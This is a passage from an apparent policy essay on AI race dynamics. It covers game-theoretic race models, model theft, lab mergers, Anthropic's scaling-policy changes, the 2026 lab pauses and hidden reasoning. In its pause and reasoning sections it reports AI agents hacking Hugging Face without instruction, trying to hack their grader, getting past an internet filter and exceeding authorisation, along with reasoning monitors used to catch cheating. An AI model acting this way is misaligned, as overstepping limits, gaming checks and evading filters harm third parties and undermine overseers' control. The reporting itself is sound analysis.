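Armstrong et al. give the same result. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive it as a special case of a more general model. They add that the rival's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, which matches the steps above because s − D = s(1 − e) when s = D/e.

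Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the rival's. How safe an American lab could be would therefore depend on how much its Chinese rivals, or Beijing, minded an American victory. With a lead of 0.4, the lab could maintain a safety level of 0.4 if the rival's enmity were 1, and 0.8 if it were 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, all of which are harder when each side suspects the other of stealing.

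### What a theft does to the leader's safety

In this model, a theft raises the thief's capability and so reduces the leader's lead, D. If e = 1 and the theft cuts D from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader still wins the race, but only by lowering its safety from 0.6 to 0.2, which doubles the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%.

The damage depends on the rival's enmity and on how much of a lead is left:

| Rival's enmity | Lead before and after the theft | Leader's safety before and after |
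|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, then 0.2 | 0.6, then 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6, then 0.2 | 1, then 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, then 0.6 | 1, then 1 |

A leader has no incentive to compromise on safety when its lead is at least e. A theft that leaves it that far ahead does not reduce safety, but the same theft from a lab with a narrow lead can reduce it greatly. Theft can also hurt a thief that stays behind. In the middle row, the thief's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 because the leader's AI is now more likely to cause a disaster that would also harm the thief.

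The analysis so far assumes that the leader knows about the theft, but real victims may not notice. In the first row, a leader that didn't notice would still think it was 0.6 ahead and keep its safety at 0.6. The thief would then overtake it and win the race with safety just below 0.4. The chance of disaster would be about 60%, compared with 80% if the leader had discovered the theft and reacted.

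A leader that wrongly believes a rival has stolen its model cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.2. Exaggerated claims about Chinese espionage could therefore reduce safety even if nothing was stolen, while accurate claims give a lab a reason to protect what is left of its lead.

### Merging domestic labs

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In the version of their model where every team knows every other team's capability, Armstrong and his co-authors draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formula gives a 42% chance of disaster for two teams and 67% for five. The risk rises because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind when there are more teams. They conclude that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites similar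 work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

A government takeover could merge several domestic labs while leaving the foreign ones in the race. Suppose the leading lab has a domestic rival 0.1 behind, with an enmity of 0.5, and a foreign rival 0.4 behind, with an enmity of 1. (Armstrong and his co-authors mention different levels of enmity as a possible extension of their model.) The domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the foreign rival limits it to 0.4/1 = 0.4. The lower limit applies, so the leader's safety is 0.2.

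If the government merges the two domestic labs, the combined project has only the foreign rival to compete with and can raise its safety level to 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. In this example, a friendly competitor just behind the leader limits safety more than a hostile one much further back.

The benefit disappears if the merger lets the foreign rival catch up. If the project loses staff or becomes bureaucratic and its foreign lead shrinks to 0.2, its safety is back at 0.2. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.1, which is lower than before the merger. Theft could have the same effect, since a merged project is a single target that contains everything worth stealing, but it might also be easier to protect than several companies with different standards. Belfield proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies, which would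 start with a pilot and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. He expects it to be more secure than separate company projects, partly because it would train its models at heavily protected sites.

Taking over one lab would not bring the benefit of a merger, because its domestic competitors would still be competing. A government could also get that benefit without owning anything. If a law required both domestic labs to keep their safety at 0.4, the domestic rival could not overtake by lowering its own. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to another way, in which a government project uses so much of the available compute that nobody else can train a frontier model.

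### Spying on a rival's progress

Spies can also report how far a rival has got without stealing anything that helps their own side build AI. In Armstrong et al.'s model, this kind of information often raises the chance of disaster. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, that chance is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

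A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. If capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners when its rival is almost as capable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this result depends on how much luck there is in the race. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors instead give team 1 a chance of winning of

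exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two teams' scores and m is the race's "decisiveness". With m = 1, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time. With m = 10, it wins 88% of the time. The original model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

In the paper's main example, a higher m means that luck matters less. Letting teams know each other's positions makes the race more dangerous when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. If luck matters little, close rivals that can see each other have a strong reason to cut corners. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chances, so even close rivals stay fairly careful when they know where they stand. Knowing a rival's position also stops a weak team from taking risks in a race it has little hope of winning.

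The paper suggests that decisiveness rises as a technology matures and researchers learn which steps lead to success. Spying on progress would then be safer early in a race than near the end. A government that thinks victory depends on a few months of extra effort will also act as if decisiveness were high. The paper warns that hype about rapid, certain progress can therefore increase the danger.

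Two Cold War races illustrate the theory. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better spying might have prevented much of that build-up. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was public and showed that the two countries were close. President Eisenhower then sped up a delayed American satellite project that he had not treated as urgent. These cases are weak evidence, because they were chosen to illustrate the model, and Sputnik also fed American fears about Soviet missiles.

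Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider races in which even the loser tests its technology. These races are closer to AI development, where trailing labs still release models. Risk rises in the simulations, partly because each side benefits less from its own caution when the other may cause a disaster anyway. They leave the decision to spy and the theft of a rival's knowledge to future research.

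### When a laggard catches up

The first model implies that shrinking the leader's lead can only reduce safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a more complicated conclusion by letting the race unfold over time. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. At any point, each can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology safely, but its rival may win first.

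A laggard with almost no chance of winning does not gamble. A state that is level with its rival is often careful, because it can compete using technology it understands. The most dangerous laggard is hostile and able to win, but only by deploying technology it does not yet understand. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is far enough behind to be tempted by a short cut but close enough not to give up.

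Theft could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how capable the thief already is. The danger increases if theft turns a hopeless laggard into a capable one, but it may fall if theft brings a hostile and already capable laggard level with the leader. Chinese labs are six to eight months behind and look much more like capable laggards than hopeless ones, so on this account theft could make the race safer.

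That case is weak for stolen model weights. In the theoretical model, a state that catches up gains knowledge, which makes it more capable and better at avoiding disasters. A state that steals only the weights gets the capability at once but much less of the knowledge. Stolen algorithmic secrets fit the theoretical model better, especially if they include what the victim learned about how its AI fails.

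Stafford and his co-authors also consider a world in which cyber-spying makes secrets impossible to keep. Equal knowledge might make two hostile rivals more careful, but openness would also turn more states into capable competitors. A state with a brief advantage would also have a reason to use it before others copied it.

There is some evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants did not face the consequences that a lab or government would, so the finding supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

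### How long a leader can slow down

A lab with a lead can use it to delay development or take other precautions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leader could pause before a follower caught up. In its model, the follower's monthly progress is its own research plus a fixed share of the gap between the two, which represents knowledge spreading from the leader. In the main example, this spread closes about 11% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress.

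If the leader stops, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, because it slows down as it gets closer and has less left to learn. A leader may therefore be able to pause for longer than the length of its lead before the follower catches up. But Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the other values to fit, so the 81% is not a measurement of how much Chinese labs copy.

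More theft would speed up the flow of knowledge and shorten the safe pause. Better access to chips would also help the follower, which would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Gan's model assumes that knowledge spreads gradually, so it does not cover the theft of a whole frontier model, which could close most of the gap at once.

Gan also finds that, in simulations, a monthly limit on risk that slows only the leading country makes that country less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely. The limit slows the leader late in the race, so the follower catches up when both have very capable AI. A merged national project that moved more slowly could create the same problem.

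Labs might also slow down without a government telling them to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady pace, and if the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, the leader has too much to lose and pauses until safety knowledge catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

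Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks an unspoken truce can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This contrasts with the finding that knowledge of a rival's capabilities can increase danger, because here the firms can use that knowledge to check on each other. It also suggests a problem with secret national projects, which may protect model weights but also hide progress from a rival that would slow down only if it could see the leader doing the same. A government could reduce the problem by letting outsiders test how capable a model is while keeping its weights and training methods secret.

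### The risk of a takeover by the lab's own government

These models leave out the possibility that a lab's own government might seize it. A simple formula can illustrate how that affects safety spending. It is an invented illustration and does not come from the research on AI races. A firm chooses its safety spending, s, to maximise

(1 − h(s))V(s) − s.

Here s is an amount of money, unlike in the race model. V(s) is the firm's value if it stays private, and h(s) is the chance that the government takes it over. The formula assumes that the owners get nothing after a takeover.

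Another dollar of safety spending is worthwhile to the firm if (1 − h)V′ − h′V is greater than 1, where V is the firm's value if it stays private and h is the chance of a takeover that the firm expects. V′ and h′ are the changes in V and h that the extra dollar causes. The dollar brings an extra benefit if safety work makes a takeover less likely (h′ is negative), but the firm has a reason to spend less if safety work makes a takeover more likely (h′ is positive).

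Suppose a firm is worth $100 billion, and a $2 billion safety programme would raise its value to $103 billion by making customers trust it more. The programme's benefit to the owners depends on what it does to the chance of a takeover:

| Chance of takeover without and with the programme | Owners' expected value without it | With it, after its cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | $100 billion | $101 billion | $1 billion |
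| 10%, 10% | $90 billion | $90.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 40%, 40% | $60 billion | $59.8 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| 10%, 5% | $90 billion | $95.85 billion | $5.85 billion |
| 10%, 15% | $90 billion | $85.55 billion | −$4.45 billion |

If accidents provoke a government takeover, preventing them can be worth far more to a company's owners than the customer trust it earns. If the government objects to the safety measures themselves, even a cheap programme that customers like can lose the owners money. A constant risk of takeover also weakens the incentive to invest in safety, because the owners may lose the company before they benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care less about future profits are more likely to race, and a constant risk of losing the company would have the same effect.

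American labs faced both kinds of pressure in 2026, although neither led to a takeover. The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline after researchers got around its safeguards, which gave labs a reason to strengthen theirs. But labs also had a reason to drop limits on military use, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping two such limits on Claude. A lab that cared only about its owners' profits might spend more on technical safeguards while letting the government use its models for any purpose.

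Such a lab might also hide accidents instead of preventing them, since a government reacts only to those it knows about. Requiring labs to report incidents would make hiding them harder. The requirement would work better if the government did not punish every lab that reported one.

The formula exaggerates the effect on shareholders in the United States, where the Constitution requires compensation. If they expected the full market price, the chance of a takeover would make little difference to them. But executives could still lose control of the company, and many care more about control than money. Export restrictions and blacklisting can also reduce a company's value without giving its owners a right to compensation.

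### What the models leave out

Nobody knows how to convert a lead of seven months into a value of D, or how to measure Beijing's enmity. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so it relies on economic theory and evidence from other industries. These suggest that firms in highly competitive markets tend to invest too little in safety when they have high fixed costs and each extra customer costs them little. The report adds that a lab may be more careful than short-term competition would suggest, in order to protect its reputation.

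Safety and speed are sometimes compatible. A commenter on *ai arms race*, a discussion of the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, argues that developers need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. An AI system that ignores its instructions is dangerous and hard to sell. Stafford and his co-authors also accept that the design that gives a state the greatest advantage may sometimes reduce shared risks.

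The race model can allow for this by assuming that some precautions don't slow development. Suppose this is true of the first 0.3 of safety and e = 1. The leader can then choose safety of D + 0.3 without falling behind. A theft that cuts its lead from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces safety from 0.9 to 0.5, the same fall as when every precaution slows development, but from a higher level. The trade-off between safety and speed remains for precautions that take time, such as holding back a finished model for months of testing.

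Stolen safety methods can also make the thief's models safer. A lab's algorithmic secrets may include ways to detect deception by a model or make it follow instructions reliably, and everyone benefits if a rival uses them. But a thief may take only what makes its models more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves do not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage AI companies to release models safely.

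Better safety methods can increase the danger by making a reckless choice look acceptable. In one example by Stafford and his co-authors, two states with fairly low enmity wait to master their most powerful technology before deploying it if each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If safety research reduces that risk to just under 17%, both deploy it before mastering it, and the overall risk rises. Larger improvements eventually make everyone safer. Safety advances are less likely to backfire between bitter rivals, which may be willing to deploy their most dangerous technology even without such advances.

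A leader can share safety methods openly instead of waiting for someone to steal them. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. A laggard that steals the discoveries gets them without agreeing to anything. In one of Gan's examples, the United States and China could sustain an agreement to pause for about 19 months, or about 25 months if both also did safety research that the other could verify.

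Finally, fear of theft can reduce spending on capability. Real labs can choose how much to invest in the race, unlike the teams in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu. Suppose a lab could gain a lead worth $12 billion by spending $10 billion on research. If there is a 40% chance that a theft would halve the value of that lead, the research is worth $9.6 billion on average, so the lab should not pay for it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that, among governments, attacks or the threat of them can stop the leader from rushing ahead. The effect will be weaker if the lab can protect its work, or if it fears falling behind so much that it would pay for the research at a loss.

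## What laboratories and governments have done about safety under these pressures

The race models predict that a lab whose lead is shrinking will take fewer precautions. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic gave up its most important promise to pause, but within months Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their work.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Since September 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to delay further training or deployment, whatever its rivals did.

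On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its existing safety policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new version separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, calls Version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

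Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, other companies and governments would be persuaded to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as RAND's SL5 standard for protecting model weights.

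Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. The company says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

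Anthropic published the new policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use, but the shared date is not evidence that one caused the other. The company did not mention the Pentagon in its stated reasons, and it probably began work well before that day, because the policy was completely rewritten and needed the board's approval.

An appendix to the policy keeps a narrower promise to delay development of "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own do not yet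 match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, keeps the appendix.

A theft could therefore release Anthropic from its own promise, so the company's rules allow the behaviour that the race model predicts. If a foreign lab obtained the weights of a highly capable Claude model, Anthropic would no longer be the only developer with such a model, and the first commitment would end. The second would probably not apply either, since a thief is unlikely to have shown that it has strong safety measures.

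It is less clear how much safety Anthropic gave up. The company says the safeguards it had already adopted came at a reasonable cost, so the old promise had not yet forced it to choose between safety and its competitive position. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments for doing so reasonable. He still prefers this to keeping a promise on paper and quietly breaking it later.

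### China's progress as an argument against regulation

The usual objection to slowing down is that China is only months behind. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", as 80,000 Hours notes. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Trump responded that "Whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "Nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Commentators such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made the same case.

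This argument has probably weakened American regulation, though nobody can say by how much. In May, for example, Trump delayed his voluntary review order because he was worried about the American lead. But he also objected to regulation for reasons that don't depend on China, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and suggesting that regulation would bankrupt the industry.

A lead of six to eight months is a good reason to reject a rule that stops American development for a year, but a poor reason to reject a 30-day review before release, because the lab can keep developing its next model during the review. The argument also assumes that China's speed is fixed. 80,000 Hours replies that Chinese labs depend on American chips. If those labs gain a lot from distilling American models, they will also have less to copy when American progress slows.

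In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the better model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. He argues that what matters militarily is a specific gap, such as the ability to attack weapons systems in a way the other side cannot detect or repair. A general ranking of models does not show whether such a gap exists.

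### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents acted as a devoted collective, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them.

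OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had less severe incidents of its own, said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

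OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. This time it said it would suspend all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

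These decisions are the best evidence that leading labs will accept delay even when they have a close rival. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same customers and had much to lose from falling behind, so a simple race model would predict that each would press on while the other waited.

Several explanations are plausible. An agent that attacks strangers' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and regulation, and customers do not want one in their own systems. The two companies also had trouble in the same weeks, so neither had to fear that the other would gain much on it. The delays were also short compared with the American lead over China. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only six days after it restarted its largest run.

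The pauses are weaker evidence about the effects of theft, because the labs were reacting to their own systems' behaviour. Anthropic later decided to delay training by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights, which shows that the threat of theft can slow a lab down. How a lab would behave after losing its lead to theft is unknown.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. In 2023, he had thought calls for a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

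By "pacing", Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders to confirm it, while training continues. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab lets independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need the government's help, partly because competition law restricts such agreements.
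3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments and find ways to check compliance.

Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping its lead "as large as possible". He asks for no sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Two months earlier, he had written that distillation cannot give China equal or better models but can bring it "to within a few months of the US frontier", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

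The two aims are compatible if the lead provides the time to slow down. Every month that Chinese labs gain by copying then leaves one month less for safety work. Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The current lead is only six to eight months, so his plan depends on widening it or persuading China to slow down too.

Those two goals may conflict. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The New Indian Express applies a race model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In one of the model's four scenarios, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful,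 but not when its supply of chips is cut. On that view, Amodei should have given more than one sentence of his essay to sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing.

The same column expresses doubt that anyone could enforce a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Amodei models such a limit on the Cold War agreements that capped numbers of missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering everyday questions.

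OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported the essay, and Altman said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position benefits if everyone agrees to slow down, and has more to lose than its rivals without such an agreement.

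Anthropic had been asking for rules that would bind its competitors as well. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). That month the company called for compulsory outside testing of the most capable models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would solve the problem of unequal burdens among American labs but would not bind labs in China.

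In November, Amodei called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and set out principles for a law, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Embedded evaluators had already started work at Anthropic. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argued that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate and that the company speeds up the race by trying to lead it.

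### Hidden reasoning

American labs hide their models' step-by-step reasoning from distillers, but that reasoning is also one of the few ways to see why a model did something. A model about to cheat on a task sometimes writes that it intends to. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught far more cheating than one with access only to its actions.

OpenAI has hidden the full text of its models' reasoning from customers since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and shows them a summary instead. In May 2025, Google also replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries, and Anthropic began to summarise Claude's longer reasoning.

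Labs hide their models' raw reasoning from customers partly to prevent copying, but they have given other reasons too. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had considered its competitive advantage, user experience, and its own ability to monitor the model. A lab that shows customers the raw reasoning has to train the model to keep it polite and harmless. The model might then learn to leave out its real intentions, and the reasoning would no longer be useful for monitoring. Anthropic said its summaries of the reasoning help to prevent misuse.

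Hiding a model's reasoning makes safety research harder for people outside the labs. Soon after o1's release, OpenAI sent warnings to users who had tried to see its hidden reasoning. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems, complained that the policy hindered his safety testing. Researchers can't fully rely on a summary of the reasoning, because the model that writes it may leave out the sentence they need. OpenAI now has a stronger reason to block requests for the full reasoning, since people linked to Moonshot have tried to extract it in bulk, and it cannot easily tell which requests come from researchers and which from people trying to copy the model.

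Outsiders can still read the full reasoning of many open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, but these are less capable than the American models whose behaviour causes the most concern. Labs could give selected researchers access to their models' full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the agents' reasoning when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and embedded evaluators could do this routinely. Labs would still choose who checks their work, unless the law gave someone else that choice.

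### What happens in simulation games

Another source of evidence is a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete over several simulated years to build AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. An expert in structured interviewing questioned the game's three senior facilitators about the patterns they had noticed.

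In the games, the companies generally raced one another. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. Teams found it hard to cooperate, and usually managed it only when a government stepped in with a partnership or a takeover. Even when they had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common.

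Players' choices are weak evidence about what real firms would do, because players don't risk their jobs or fortunes and won't have to answer to customers or a court if they release a dangerous system. The game was designed around a race and meant to teach people about catastrophic risks, so races and catastrophes are to be expected. The findings are also the recollections of three people who ran the sessions and helped write the paper, and dramatic games are easier to remember than dull ones.

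The games are more useful for showing how people reason about rivals. Participants who knew that the stakes were imaginary and that the exercise was about safety still found reasons to put safety off. Real executives face stronger temptations to do so, but they also face pressure from employees, insurers and regulators, whom the game leaves out. The pauses of 2026 suggest that this pressure matters.

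### Would a state-run project be safer?

A government project that absorbed all the domestic labs would have no rivals at home, no investors waiting for the next product and more help with security. It would also have more reason than a company to care about harm to the whole country.

But a government might want to win even more than a company does. A company that comes second loses sales, while officials who believe that nothing else would matter if China led will accept a great deal of risk to stay in front. China would probably also mind a victory by an American military project more than one by Google, and in the race model, the more a rival minds losing, the less room the leader has for precautions.

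A national project could also provoke an attack. In Intelligence Rising, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could. A single government project would increase that fear.

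Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how to make such a project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether it should exist. Her recommendations include:

- **A board that can say no.** Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models.
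- **Planned stopping points.** The project would have to make a case for safety before each new stage, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.
- **Protected dissent.** Staff could raise concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it.
- **Separate risk monitors.** One team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and different people would be responsible for reducing it.

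She also suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These proposals show what the experts were worried about, but not whether a government would adopt them. A secret project has no competitors, journalists or outside researchers to expose its mistakes, so it has to build substitutes for them. Leaders in a hurry could ignore an internal audit much more easily than a published one, which is why the board's legal power matters so much.

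The Manhattan Project shows how secrecy can create danger. The Army would not tell workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, how the material they handled could start a nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and found workers storing the material dangerously. Los Alamos had to insist that the Army let Feynman explain the physics to the workers, because they needed to understand it to store the material safely.

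General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, wanted a result from the first test before President Truman began talks with Stalin at Potsdam. The test went ahead on 16 July 1945, although the project's meteorologist had recommended later dates. Radioactive dust fell on ranches in New Mexico. The Army had prepared to evacuate people but left nearby families where they were, and told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. The plutonium plants at Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air during the 1940s, and the government did not disclose the extent until 1986.

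The Manhattan Project's leaders paid some attention to danger. They put the plants in remote places, employed doctors to study radiation, and had physicists calculate whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They were most careless with people who could not complain because they did not know they were at risk.

State control does not always weaken safety. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and says it has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for more than 30 years, held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which gave him authority that ordinary commanders could not override. The Navy also had a strong reason to be careful, since foreign ports would probably have turned its ships away after a serious accident.

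An AI project would resemble the Manhattan Project more closely if officials believed they were months from a decisive weapon. It would have a foreign rival and a deadline, and the people most exposed to a failure would know little about the project. A board with legal powers would help most then, but Congress would have to create it before the emergency.
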